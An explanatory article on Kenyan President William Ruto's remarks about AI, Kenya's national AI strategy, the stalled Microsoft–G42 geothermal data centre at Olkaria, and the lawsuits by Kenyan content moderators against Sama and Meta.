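# William Ruto on AI, Kenya's AI strategy and Kenyan data workers

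## Ruto's career and what he has said about AI

William Ruto has been President of Kenya since September 2022. He talks about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly as a source of online jobs for young people, foreign investment in data centres and faster public services. He has warned about it less often, mostly in speeches abroad in 2024. AI matters more to Kenya than the size of its economy would suggest, because foreign technology companies buy much of the manual work behind their AI systems and social media platforms from firms in Nairobi.

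Ruto entered Parliament in 1997, ran the agriculture ministry from 2008 to 2010, and became Deputy President to Uhuru Kenyatta in 2013. The International Criminal Court tried him over the violence that followed the 2007 election, but its judges ended the case in 2016 because the prosecution's evidence was too weak. Kenyatta later backed Raila Odinga to succeed him, but Ruto narrowly beat Odinga in the presidential election on 9 August 2022. Ruto (2022) addressed the UN General Assembly that September as its newest head of state, six years after he last appeared there as Kenyatta's deputy.

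Ruto can run for a second and final term in August 2027. Protests against tax rises, led by young people, forced him to drop a finance bill in 2024. He offers digital work to the same young people. Kihaki reported in *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears* that the government has no dedicated budget for AI, which raises doubts about how ready it is to regulate the technology before the vote.

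### Digital work in the Bottom-Up agenda

Ruto's economic programme is the Bottom-Up Economic Transformation Agenda. He campaigned on it in 2022 as the reverse of trickle-down growth, with the state directing credit and investment first to farmers, small traders and casual workers, whom he called "hustlers". The programme has five main parts. Four are farming, small business, housing and health care, and the fifth includes the Digital Superhighway, a plan for fibre-optic cable, public Wi-Fi and online government services.

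In his *Speech during the IBM Research-Africa Labs 10th Anniversary Celebrations* (2023), Ruto said that technology's role in the programme is both to compete as an industry in its own right and to raise output in all the others. He promised a digital hub in every constituency and 100,000 kilometres of "last-mile" connections to homes and offices. In his *State of the Nation Address* (2025) he told Parliament that the government had added 24,000 kilometres of fibre, nearly 1,500 public Wi-Fi hotspots and 300 hubs.

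The online services run through eCitizen, a government portal where Kenyans apply and pay for things such as permits and certificates. At the IBM event in September 2023, Ruto said 10,000 services were online and aimed to have every service there by the end of that year. Five months later, in his *Remarks at the World Governments Summit* (2024), he said over 80% were online and moved the deadline for reaching 100% to the end of 2024. By November 2025 the count was 22,500, up from fewer than 400 when he took office, but he did not say how many services there were in total. All of these figures show large growth, but it is harder to tell how close the government came to putting every service online.

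The digital programme also aims to create jobs. Ruto told Parliament that nearly 2 million young people had trained in digital skills and that 300,000 were earning a living online. He credited a growing outsourcing sector and two government schemes: Ajira, which prepares people for online freelance work, and Jitume, which puts computers and training into colleges. Even if all 300,000 had gone through the training, they would make up about one in seven trainees.

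Outsourcing means paying another firm to do work that a company's own staff could do. Kenyan law and press call the trade business process outsourcing, or BPO. It includes call centres, bookkeeping, data labelling and content moderation. Data labelling is marking text, images or video by hand to train or test AI systems, such as by drawing a box around each pedestrian in thousands of street photographs. Content moderation is reviewing users' posts and removing those that break a social media platform's rules. People who do either job are called data workers. Their employer is usually an outsourcing company, such as Sama, while a client company, such as Meta or OpenAI, buys the work. This arrangement is the background to later lawsuits over who is responsible for the workers' claims, and to a promise Ruto made to the outsourcing companies.

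### The speeches, 2023 to 2026

Ruto did not mention AI in his General Assembly address of 21 September 2023, *Multilateralism on Trial* (2023), which he devoted to debt, climate finance, Haiti and the Security Council. A week later, at the anniversary of IBM, a supplier, he listed what AI-driven analysis could do for medical diagnosis, fraud detection and farm yields. He asked IBM to help more Kenyans reach doctoral level in technical subjects, at no cost, and to open its laboratory to Kenyan universities and ministries. He named no risk from AI and dwelt only on the danger to computer systems in general, saying that cybersecurity had become a priority because the government was about to put all its services online.

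Ruto made his fullest argument about AI at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 13 February 2024. He began by conceding that all change has winners and losers, and that the computer age was causing a "mass extinction of professions and ways of life" while creating new ones. He also said governments should watch for antisocial uses and reckless experiments with unsafe technology, but that such worries must never be a reason to delay solutions to pressing needs.

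Press coverage of this speech has been slightly misleading. Otieno (2024), in *Ruto urges world leaders to embrace technology*, wrote that "fear of the unknown" drives most resistance to AI, and that Ruto insisted the benefits outweighed the risks. Neither claim is in the official text, where Ruto makes a milder point about innovation in general, that fear of the unknown "can be a real and huge drawback to progress". He may have added something at the podium, since Otieno reports at least one detail that is missing from the script. But the passages Otieno quotes at length follow the script closely, and these two claims appear only in paraphrase, so they are probably the reporter's interpretation.

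Ruto based his Dubai argument on Kenyan experience. He began with M-Pesa, the mobile money service that the telecoms company Safaricom had launched 17 years earlier. Banks protested that Safaricom was banking without a licence, but Kenya let the service go ahead. Ruto said it now moved $1.2 billion a day for 61 million customers in eight countries. His example of remote work was Brian Kipchumba, a diploma student he had met in the village of Kaiboi, who worked from a laptop for an AI company in Germany. He added that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had told him Apple employed about 23,000 Kenyans in Nairobi. Ruto gave no other source for that number and did not say what these people do, so the figure is weak evidence.

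Ruto wanted other governments to urgently develop a framework for deploying AI, and perhaps to create a dedicated multilateral agency to which countries would contribute money and knowledge. He did not specify the agency's powers. It would address how humanity will flourish in the future, a broader subject than AI.

Over the next seven months he became more critical, at least in front of richer countries. In his *Statement during the 2024 Korea-Africa Summit* (2024), he still simply asked for more technology transfer, listing AI among the fields. His *Remarks during the G7 Summit* (2024), given in Italy on 14 June, contain the fullest list of AI risks in any of these speeches. He praised AI's effect on productivity and cited the planned Microsoft–G42 data centre in Kenya as an example of what partnership could build. He then said that people could turn AI into a weapon to sharpen biases,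 spread extreme ideologies and enable other abuses. He also said that a few countries were accumulating the capabilities and the benefits, which could deepen existing inequality. He asked the G7 to distribute both the benefits and the governance of AI fairly, and to include people from regions that had been left out before.

Ruto's *Remarks during the Summit of the Future Plenary Meeting* (2024), delivered at the UN on 22 September, contained two sentences on AI. He said that AI was widening the global digital divide and that Africa, which holds resources the technology industry needs, was getting "disproportionately low benefits". Four days later, in his *Statement during the General Debate of the 79th Session* (2024), he named military AI and autonomous weapons as new problems for arms control. He also offered African clean energy to data centres in that address.

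At home, Ruto has described AI as a tool the state already uses. According to *President Ruto champions use of AI to enhance public service delivery*, an undated Eastleigh Voice report, he proposed a chatbot for eCitizen and said that AI could reduce waiting times and fraud. The report also recounts earlier remarks in which he said the government was using AI to distribute subsidised fertiliser and to assess parents' finances when deciding how much university funding a student receives. It was considering the same approach for health cover, and Parliament was still working on the legislation at the time. His description could fit an ordinary statistical formula as well as a trained model, but the difference hardly matters to a family whose income the system gets wrong. He called for responsible use of public data but did not discuss how such a family might contest the result.

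Kenya launched its national AI strategy in March 2025. That September, in his *Statement during the General Debate of the 80th Session* (2025), Ruto told the UN General Assembly that technological disruption was outpacing governance, listing this alongside war, inequality and pandemics. He mentioned AI once, among the sectors in which Kenya was preparing for climate change.

In his State of the Nation address on 20 November 2025, Ruto said Kenya must add 10,000 megawatts of generating capacity within seven years, partly because AI and data centres, like factories, need electricity on a large scale. At the time, the country had only 2,300 megawatts of steady supply. Power was one of four national priorities, along with education and skills, irrigated farming and transport. He put their combined cost at 5 trillion shillings or more (about $39 billion at the exchange rate he quoted).

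Ruto said less about AI in his 2026 speeches than one might expect. In his prepared *Remarks during the First Graduation to Award Masters Degrees* (2026) at the National Intelligence and Research University, on 17 February, he spoke of cyber warfare and research spending but did not mention AI, though an intelligence university would seem a natural place to discuss AI and security. He did not name AI in his *Statement during a Public Lecture at LUISS School of Government* (2026), in Rome on 21 April, either, but there he came closest to stating a general principle on the subject. He said that governance systems were struggling to match the pace of technology, and that an innovative state "does not merely regulate technology; it harnesses it".

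On 12 May, Ruto gave his *Opening Statement during the Africa Forward Summit 2026* in Nairobi, where he chaired the summit with the French president Emmanuel Macron. He mentioned AI twice, both times as something young Africans need skills for, and named no risk from it. He asked for investment in place of aid and rejected a future in which Africa exports raw minerals while advanced manufacturing and innovation happen elsewhere. When he went to New York for the UN General Assembly in September 2026, allAfrica's *Ruto Takes Kenya's Agenda to Unga 81 As World Leaders Gather* (2026) listed AI among the interests he would press, after energy, infrastructure, manufacturing, health and farming.

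### Catastrophic risk and Kenya's place in AI diplomacy

People who worry about catastrophe from AI usually fear that someone might use it to do harm on a huge scale, say by designing a biological weapon or disabling a country's power grid, or that AI systems might escape the control of those who run them. Ruto came closest to discussing such misuse in his 2024 General Assembly statement, where he mentioned cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and, separately, AI in the military domain. He treated military AI as a matter for arms-control rules, and used the word "catastrophic" only for nuclear war, a paragraph later. He did not mention loss of control over AI in his General Assembly addresses of 2023 to 2025, at the G7, in Dubai, in Rome or at the Africa Forward Summit.

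Ruto also says almost nothing about dependence on foreign AI systems, although he clearly has something like it in mind when he asks for technology transfer and local industry. The only account of him warning about it is an iAfrica article, which reports that he cautioned against overdependence on AI and against disinformation, and said that poorly supervised AI tools could weaken national security and widen inequality. The article is weak evidence because it is undated, contains no direct quotation and is vague about where he spoke. If it is accurate, Ruto is more cautious about AI than his official texts suggest.

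His position on global AI governance is more consistent. He wants Africa to have a seat in the bodies that make the rules and a share of the income from the technology, much as he has long campaigned for permanent African seats on the UN Security Council. He has said much less about what the rules should require of the companies that build AI.

That work falls to his officials. Kenya leads the negotiations on AI and data governance for the G77 plus China, the bloc through which developing countries bargain at the UN, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya takes centre stage in shaping Africa’s AI future* (2025). The article also credits Kenya with a past role on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, though members served as individuals and the Kenyan member was Philip Thigo, Ruto's special envoy on technology. Kenya was also a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes,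 which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 so that governments could compare methods of testing advanced AI models. Kenyan officials therefore attend meetings about dangers that Ruto leaves out of his speeches. Their participation is evidence of Kenyan policy, but it doesn't show that Ruto shares Thigo's views or the network's.

### Jobs gained and jobs lost

Ruto's optimism about AI depends on it creating enough work to make up for the work it destroys. In Dubai, he gave no figures for either. He asserted that new professions replace old ones, as they did in the age of petroleum, and used M-Pesa and the remote workers to support this claim.

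M-Pesa is a fair warning against letting established firms decide which inventions a country may have. Its opponents were banks, alarmed by a competitor without a licence. But the service created work for a large network of human agents who take in and pay out cash, so we can learn little from it about what happens to workers when a technology does their tasks for them.

The remote jobs that Ruto presents as AI's promise may be among the easiest for AI to take. Kipchumba can work for a German company from a village in Kenya because the work travels over the internet as text, code or images, and AI systems deliver their work in the same form. A company that already sends tasks to a worker in Kaiboi has done much of the reorganising it would need to send them to a model. The savings would then go to the client abroad. Ruto made part of this argument himself when he told the UN that Africa's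 benefits were disproportionately low. Kenya could end up worse off even if AI creates more work than it eliminates worldwide.

Ruto's reply is a better argument than the one about M-Pesa. He said in Dubai that a country that gives up the benefits of progress in the hope of security risks losing both. Kenya cannot stop a firm in Berlin from automating. If it kept AI out, it could lose the outsourced work anyway and miss out on better diagnoses and quicker services. This is a sound case for adopting AI, but it does not show that new jobs will make up for those lost, and in that speech he offered no plan for the professions he expected to disappear.

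Ruto said in a lecture in Rome that up to 12 million young Africans enter the labour market each year, but only about 3 million formal jobs are created. Kenya has between 3% and 4% of the continent's people. If its share of the shortfall is similar, about 300,000 to 350,000 young Kenyans miss out on formal work each year. That is at least as many as the total number of people Ruto said were earning a living online in November 2025, which includes freelancers and call-centre staff whose work may have nothing to do with AI. In the Rome lecture, he called industrialisation the most viable way to absorb Africa's growing workforce.

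## The national AI strategy and the Microsoft–G42 data centre

The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) is a ministry document that sets out the country's plan for turning AI into jobs and local industry. William Kabogo, then the new cabinet secretary for information, communications and the digital economy, wrote the foreword and launched the strategy in Nairobi on 27 March 2025. In the acknowledgements, John Tanui, the ministry's senior civil servant, thanks the cabinet secretary for "her support", so much of the drafting probably happened under Kabogo's predecessor, Margaret Ndung'u.

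The EU and the German development ministry helped pay for the work. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international body, ran the project, with Timothy Waema of the University of Nairobi as lead consultant. The team interviewed officials and companies, held town halls and ran an online survey that received answers from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties. A 24-person working group then helped choose the priorities. Its members came from Safaricom, Microsoft, the ministry, the German aid agency, law firms, the Tony Blair Institute and elsewhere, but none came from a trade union.

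### What the strategy contains

The ministry wants Kenya to lead its region in AI research and in selling the results. It organises the plan around three pillars:

- **Digital infrastructure:** faster broadband, local data centres and green electricity to run them.
- **Data:** rules for sharing data safely, and datasets good enough to train AI models on.
- **Research and innovation:** AI models built in Kenya for Kenyan languages and problems.

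Governance, training, investment, and ethics and inclusion are the four "enablers" that support the pillars. The priority sectors, which the ministry ties to Ruto's Bottom-Up agenda, are health, education, farming, public services, security, small businesses, the creative industries and sustainability. Its fairly modest examples include a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy in local languages, a system that recommends fertilisers, and farming advice translated into audio.

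The ministry wants three data centres capable of running AI within five years, which looks achievable because Kenya already has several commercial ones. It also wants a national factory making AI chips in the same period, which does not look achievable. Only a few companies in the world can run advanced chip factories, which cost billions of dollars and need very steady electricity and water. The ministry itself lists unreliable supplies of both among Kenya's constraints. Most of its indicators are also counts without targets, such as the number of semiconductors manufactured, so it will be hard to tell in 2030 whether the plan worked.

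Data sovereignty, the idea that a country's own laws and institutions should control data about its people, is a theme throughout the document. The ministry worries that Kenya stores and processes much of its data in foreign data centres, which could expose it to privacy breaches and outside manipulation. It proposes stricter rules on keeping data in Kenya and controls on cross-border data transfers. But it also counts a $1 billion commitment from Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 as one of Kenya's strengths. A foreign-owned data centre in Kenya would keep the data in the country but not fully under Kenyan control. For example, a 2018 US law, the CLOUD Act, allows American authorities to order a US company to hand over data it stores abroad.

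The ministry's main safety concerns are misuse (automated cyberattacks, disinformation and unauthorised surveillance) and biased or discriminatory systems. It proposes safety standards, audits and a national AI risk and safety institute. Kenya did not yet have such an institute, although it belonged to the international network of such institutes. The ministry preferred to start with "soft" regulation and to write an AI act later, as the technology matured in Kenya.

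The strategy mentions data workers in two passages that are hard to reconcile. The ministry praises a young, digitally skilled workforce in its list of strengths and mentions the labelling work that Kenyans do for companies such as Sama. In its summary of the interviews, it reports that many Kenyans in AI are stuck in entry-level jobs such as data annotation, another name for labelling, and need a way to move up. The closest thing to a remedy is a proposal to review several laws, including employment law, to reflect the demands of AI. Participants in the town halls also asked the government to consider a welfare system for workers who lose their jobs to automation. The ministry's response is about as vague as Ruto's remarks in Dubai, promising to address displacement "proactively".

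### Criticism, the draft policy and the AI bill

The strategy is not legally binding, as the legal blog Inside Privacy noted. It commits the government politically, but a Kenyan harmed by an AI system can't rely on it in court. TechTrendsKE's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025-2030 Unveiled* also reported complaints from the launch that Kenyan universities do not produce enough graduates ready to work in AI and that the government has a mixed record of delivering large projects. *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University, is more favourable and describes Kenya as the 16th African country to publish such a plan. It is not an outside view, however, because two people from the centre had worked on the strategy.

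Kabogo answered some of this at the launch. He suggested bringing students who had studied AI into the public service, and said that AI would create new kinds of work as well as automate some tasks. According to Citizen Digital's *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*, he also promised that within four months, or by late July 2025, he would send Parliament an AI bill covering both regulation and funding.

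A year after that deadline, the ministry had not yet produced a bill. In July 2026 it published a draft of the Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy for public comment. *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data* (Ogada, 2026) reported that the policy would guide the writing of an AI Governance Act. A separate text, the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026, was also under discussion. *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* (Monyango) argued that institutions which use AI for hiring, lending or insurance must answer for the outcomes. The 2026 bill is probably not the one Kabogo promised, since the ministry still described its own act as forthcoming.

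The draft policy describes protections for the public more specifically than the strategy does. Companies would have to tell Kenyans when they are dealing with an AI system. People could question important decisions made by an algorithm or ask for a review, for example if a family disagreed with an automated decision on university funding. Data generated in Kenya would fall under Kenyan law, whoever owned the platform. A new national council would coordinate the work, and a Kenya AI Safety Institute would check high-risk systems for bias and security before organisations used them widely. All of this depends on Parliament passing an act. Until then, the main protection is the Data Protection Act of 2019, which covers personal data and some automated decisions.

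Ruto's Cabinet formed a committee to coordinate AI policy across government, Capital FM reported on 30 June in *Govt Unveils AI Committee to Steer National Strategy* (2026). Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy*, describes it as a standing Cabinet committee set up to drive the AI strategy. That gives AI a permanent place near the top of government, but the committee came 15 months after the strategy's launch.

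### Who pays for the strategy

Press reports put the cost of the strategy at 152 billion shillings but disagree on whether the government has allocated the money. TechTrendsKE wrote that it had and that the strategy was "fully funded". Citizen Digital wrote that the government requires at least 152 billion shillings by 2030, half of it for digital infrastructure. The Standard also called the sum, about $1.18 billion, an implementation cost, and said that the government had not fully worked out how to finance it. The figure is almost certainly a cost rather than an allocation, because Kenya approves its budget one year at a time and a ministry cannot allocate money through to 2030 at a launch event.

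Kihaki's November 2026 report that AI has no dedicated budget is compatible with the earlier figure of 152 billion shillings, which is an estimate of what the plan would cost. Some public money still reaches AI indirectly, since the state pays for fibre, digital hubs and university courses under other budget headings. Spread evenly over five years, the estimate comes to about 30 billion shillings a year, but without a budget line it is hard for Parliament or anyone else to check how much of that the government is spending.

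The ministry seems to have expected private investors to provide much of the money. Half of the 152 billion shillings, or 76 billion, is for infrastructure. The Microsoft–G42 data centre alone would have brought in about 130 billion shillings, so losing it matters a great deal for the strategy's first pillar.

### The deal at Olkaria

Olkaria is a geothermal field near Naivasha, in the Rift Valley, about 100 kilometres northwest of Nairobi. Power stations there drive turbines with steam from hot underground rock, which provides steadier power than wind or solar and suits a data centre because its servers run day and night. The state-controlled generating company KenGen owns a 342-hectare industrial park on the field, where it offers companies power close to the source. Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026) describes a planned division of labour in which G42 usually leads on the buildings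 and equipment, and Microsoft supplies the software and its cloud platform, Azure.

Before Ruto's trip to Washington, G42 had agreed with a Kenyan company, EcoCloud, to build a data centre that would start with 100 megawatts (MW) of geothermal power and might grow to one gigawatt (1,000 MW). Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. On 24 April 2024 Ruto announced on social media that Kenya would begin building a one-gigawatt data centre in Naivasha with Microsoft, EcoCloud and G42. Eastleigh Voice's *State to set up Africa's green energy data centre in Naivasha* reproduced his post.

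The larger announcement came a month later, during Ruto's state visit to the United States, the first by an African head of state in nearly two decades. Microsoft and G42 promised an initial $1 billion for a package that included the data centre, AI models in local languages, an innovation laboratory, digital training and better internet connections. The campus would host a new Azure "region", a group of data centres from which Microsoft would sell computing services to governments and businesses across East Africa.

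The parties signed a letter of intent in Washington, according to Renewable Energy Magazine (2024). Ruto later called it a contract, but a letter of intent normally records what the parties hope to agree. The companies planned to open the data centre within 24 months of signing the definitive agreements. Tech Labari's *Kenya’s $1 Billion Data Center Project Stalls* gives May 2026 as the launch target. That was 24 months after the letter, which left no time to negotiate the final terms. In May 2026, there was no data centre at Olkaria, and Microsoft's list of regions included none in East Africa.

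### "Half of Kenya"

In April 2026, Ruto said that turning on the data centre would have meant "switching off half of Kenya" (The Star, 2026). He said he had learned about the problem only after returning from the United States, when officials told him that a single data centre needed 1,000 MW (Citizen Digital, *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*).

His claim is more accurate by some measures of the electricity system than by others. Citizen Digital quoted him as putting the national supply at 2,300 MW, while Tech Labari quoted him as saying 3,000 MW. Most reports put installed capacity, the most that all the country's power stations could produce together in ideal conditions, at between 3,000 and 3,300 MW, and the table uses 3,200 MW. Peak demand, the most that customers draw at one moment, was roughly 2,300 MW in 2025.

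| Size of the data centre | Share of installed capacity (3,200 MW) | Share of peak demand (2,300 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Full size, 1,000 MW | 31% | 43% |
| First phase, 100 MW | 3% | 4% |

At full size, the data centre would have needed a little under a third of Kenya's installed capacity, or somewhat less than half of its peak demand. Peak demand is the fairer comparison because Kenya can't run all its power stations at full output at once. Solar panels produce nothing during the evening peak, wind power varies, and dams run low in a drought. By that measure, "half of Kenya" is only a slight exaggeration. Ruto also said that the country was already load-shedding (cutting off some customers in turn to keep the grid stable) between 5 pm and 10 pm every day.

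The first phase, at 100 MW, would have burdened a strained grid, but it would not have shut down anything close to half the country. Kenya could have started there and added power stations before the site grew. A shortage of electricity is a good reason not to build the whole gigawatt now, but it is a weaker explanation for why the companies had not built the first phase.

Ruto's account of when he found out is also doubtful. He wrote in his own post of April 2024, a month before he flew to Washington, that the project's size was one gigawatt (1,000 MW). He may have meant that nobody had explained to him what a gigawatt would do to the grid. If so, the government announced one of the largest private investments in Kenya's history without making a simple comparison of its power needs with the national supply.

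Ruto still used the story to argue for the power programme he had already put to Parliament. His target was now a total of 10,000 MW, according to Capital FM's *Ruto links power push to Microsoft-led data centre investment* (2026). The full data centre would use a tenth of that capacity.

### The capacity guarantee

Bloomberg reported a different reason. According to Techeconomy's summary of that report, the talks stalled because Kenya could not give guarantees at the level the companies wanted. Microsoft and G42 had asked the government for a capacity guarantee, which is a promise to pay for a fixed amount of computing capacity each year.

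They would have had reason to ask, because most of a data centre's costs come before it earns anything. Few customers in East Africa buy cloud computing on the scale of a gigawatt, or even of 100 MW. An annual payment commitment shifts much of the risk to the government, which owes the money whether or not its ministries use the machines. A government with no budget line for AI would have struggled to make that promise, and the loss of Ruto's finance bill a month after the state visit left even less room for new commitments.

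Tech Labari's report supports the financial explanation, saying that the Treasury reportedly withheld final approval for the government's share of the infrastructure support. This report and Techeconomy's account of Bloomberg's reporting are both second-hand, so neither settles the question, but both are consistent with the failure of even the small first phase to start.

Ruto's version has some merit too. Even 4% of peak demand is hard to spare when households are losing power every evening, and few politicians would want to defend supplying a foreign company's servers first. New geothermal wells and turbines for the site would have avoided that problem, but investors will usually pay for them years in advance only if a customer has promised to buy the power, so the two explanations are connected. On the available evidence, the electricity shortage limited how large the project could become,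 and the disagreement over the guarantee is more likely to have stopped it from starting.

Whether the problem was electricity or the guarantee matters politically for Ruto. The power programme he already wants would address an electricity shortage. But if the problem was the guarantee, the investment he presented as a sign of foreign confidence depended on the Kenyan government committing taxpayers' money to buy its services, which he did not mention in his remarks about switching off half the country.

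### Where the project stands

Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reported on 6 May that the project was unlikely to go ahead. Kenyan officials, including Tanui, replied that they had not abandoned it. A smaller 60 MW plan with EcoCloud would take less than 3% of peak demand. That would be a sensible size for Kenya to start with, though far smaller than the gigawatt Ruto announced.

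In August 2026 the Greek company Amaco Energy Group proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would run entirely off the national grid (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). It is only a proposal, and Olkaria shows how little an announced sum guarantees. If Amaco did build it, Kenya would avoid the blackouts but would not get the new public power supply that Ruto hopes such projects will justify.

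Microsoft had not formally withdrawn from Olkaria by the autumn. In September it appointed Angela Nganga, whose background is in public policy and government relations, to lead its business in East Africa. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called the data centre the company's "most stalled African project" in its headline. Her experience would be useful for restarting talks with the government, but the appointment alone is weak evidence that Microsoft plans to do so.

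Microsoft told staff on 12 October that it was closing the engineering operations of its Africa Development Centre in Nairobi, according to *Microsoft's Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (Whitehead, 2026). The closure may be unrelated to Olkaria. But engineering jobs like these are the kind of skilled work that the AI strategy promises to people now stuck in data labelling. A data centre would not have replaced those jobs, because it needs few staff once it is running.

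## Data workers, their lawsuits and the outsourcing bill

Sama is an American outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi. From 2019 to early 2023 it employed moderators there to review posts on Facebook, which Meta owns, and for a few months a smaller team labelled text for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Many of the moderators later sued both Sama and Meta. Ruto wants foreign companies to send Kenya much more of this work, and in December 2024 he told outsourcing companies that the law had changed and nobody would take them to court again. Parliament had passed no such law, and the bill closest to his description would make it easier to sue outsourcing companies.

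### The work for Meta and OpenAI

Facebook's moderators in Nairobi reviewed posts that users or software had flagged, including footage of rapes, murders and war crimes. TIME reported that some moderators earned as little as $1.50 an hour. Its first investigation, in 2022, found that Sama had recruited young people from across Africa, some of whom expected to work in a call centre. Many developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and some lost their jobs after asking for better conditions and planning a strike. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing". Meta also denies wrongdoing.

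From late 2021, Sama's staff labelled data for OpenAI. They read passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hatred, and marked what kind of harmful material each contained. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that could recognise such text and help keep it out of ChatGPT's answers. According to a second TIME investigation, published in January 2023, OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, while the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama replied that the fee also had to cover its buildings, managers and staff benefits. The difference was therefore not all profit, but OpenAI was still paying at least six times what the labellers received.

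OpenAI said Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health care, and Sama said it offered them counselling. Sama ended the contract early, in 2022.

The best evidence of psychological harm comes from the moderators' court case. In December 2024 their lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, who had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of about 185 claimants, a very high rate. The claimants had volunteered for the assessments and had a stake in the result, and a diagnosis alone can't show how much of an illness the job caused. But the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis lists repeatedly watching horrific videos for work as a possible cause of PTSD.

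### The moderators' suits

Daniel Motaung, a South African whom Sama had dismissed after he tried to organise his colleagues, sued Sama and Meta in Nairobi in May 2022. In March 2023 more than 180 moderators brought a second suit after Sama decided to stop moderating for Meta and made them redundant. Allegations across the two cases include human trafficking, discrimination, unfair dismissal and deliberate infliction of mental harm. Mercy Mutemi, a Kenyan lawyer, leads both cases with help from Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports lawsuits against technology companies.

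Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it and that it had never directly employed the moderators. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that both suits could go ahead in Kenya, but it did not decide whether the moderators should win. TIME expected both cases to reach trial in 2025 unless the Supreme Court stepped in. In November 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) still described the legal fight as a test of whether Meta can disclaim responsibility for people it never formally employed.

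In August 2026, 30 former moderators filed new claims seeking a total of 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama's Kenyan subsidiary, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That is 120 million shillings, or more than $900,000, per moderator. One of them accuses the companies of intimidating workers and dismissing anyone who did not obey.

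A separate suit against Meta in Nairobi had a High Court hearing scheduled for 12 November 2026. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan legal institute filed it, alleging that Facebook's algorithms spread hatred during the war in Tigray. The High Court held that it had jurisdiction because Facebook was running a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed, as Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*. That ruling bears on the moderators' position because those who worked at the centre have at least as close a connection to Kenya.

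### Can a client company be liable?

Employment duties normally fall on the company that signed the worker's contract. Meta hired Sama, and Sama signed the moderators' contracts, so on paper Sama alone was their employer. The moderators ask the court to look at who ran the work. They say Meta in effect supervised them, set the terms of the job, and designed and managed the software they used. In June 2023 a judge of the employment court accepted much of this in a provisional ruling and treated Meta as the main employer, with Sama as its agent. A trial could still reverse that finding.

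The moderators also rely on Kenya's constitution, which gives every person a right to fair labour practices and binds private companies as well as the state. Such a claim does not depend entirely on who signed the employment contract.

Whether Meta is liable matters to the workers because it has far more money than Sama to pay compensation. Meta could also change the software or reduce the amount of violent material each person has to watch, which a contractor may have no power to do. If only Sama is liable, Meta has less reason to make those changes.

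On the other side, a client pays an outsourcing company partly to take over the duties of an employer. If Meta were liable for every dismissal or payroll error at its contractors, it might supervise them much more closely or send the work elsewhere. This is a good argument against making clients liable for decisions they had no part in, but it is much weaker when the client designed the job that caused the injury.

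### Ruto's promise

Ruto said at a town hall meeting in Nairobi on 9 December 2024 that Sama had run into "real trouble" in court and had planned to move to Uganda. Then he told the outsourcing companies that the law had changed, "so nobody will take you to court again on any matter". He presented this as a way for Kenya to compete with India and the Philippines for jobs.

TIME reported at the time that Ruto was preparing to sign a bill. A second bill with exactly the same title as the outsourcing bill was waiting for his signature that day. The government printer had published the outsourcing bill itself four weeks earlier, and the Senate did not give it a first reading until March 2025.

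| | The outsourcing bill | The other bill |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Senate Bill No. 51 of 2024 | National Assembly Bill No. 49 of 2024 |
| Main subjects | Foreign investment, outsourced and remote work, housing, counterfeit goods | Banks, microfinance, product standards |
| Stage on 9 December 2024 | Awaiting first reading | Awaiting Ruto's signature |
| Outcome | Still a bill | Law from 27 December 2024 |

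Ruto signed the other bill on 11 December, two days after the meeting, according to *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), a record kept by Mzalendo, which tracks Kenya's Parliament. It is now Act No. 20 of 2024, according to Kenya Law's *Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2024). Kenyans.co.ke reported that Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader and sponsor of the outsourcing bill, had described his proposals on X as a "two-part bill" of changes that industry wanted. Ruto may therefore have thought he was about to sign the whole package. If so, he was wrong about which half was ready and what the other half would do.

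Journalists, too, have confused the outsourcing bill with the act that Ruto had already signed. Kipruto (2026) wrote in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that the bill primarily targets banking and microfinance, which are subjects of the act.

### What the bill would change

Clauses 10 to 12 are the ones that matter to data workers. Clauses 10 and 12 would rewrite the definitions in Kenya's main employment and workplace safety laws, so that "employee" expressly includes someone who works remotely or on site for an outsourcing company. Clause 11 would add a new section, 5A, to the Employment Act, with two duties for any employer that is an outsourcing company or provides IT-enabled services:

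- **Tools:** it must make sure that employees have the equipment they need, even if somebody else who benefits from their work owns it.
- **Claims:** it must answer for any claim that an employee brings in relation to the employment contract, and it can't defend itself by arguing that it was not the one who benefited from the work.

If a data labeller in Nairobi sued the outsourcing company that employs her for unpaid overtime today, the company might reply that it only supplied staff, and that an American client set the hours and benefited from her work. Section 5A would rule out that defence. Ruto promised outsourcing companies that nobody would sue them again, but this section would make such a claim easier to win.

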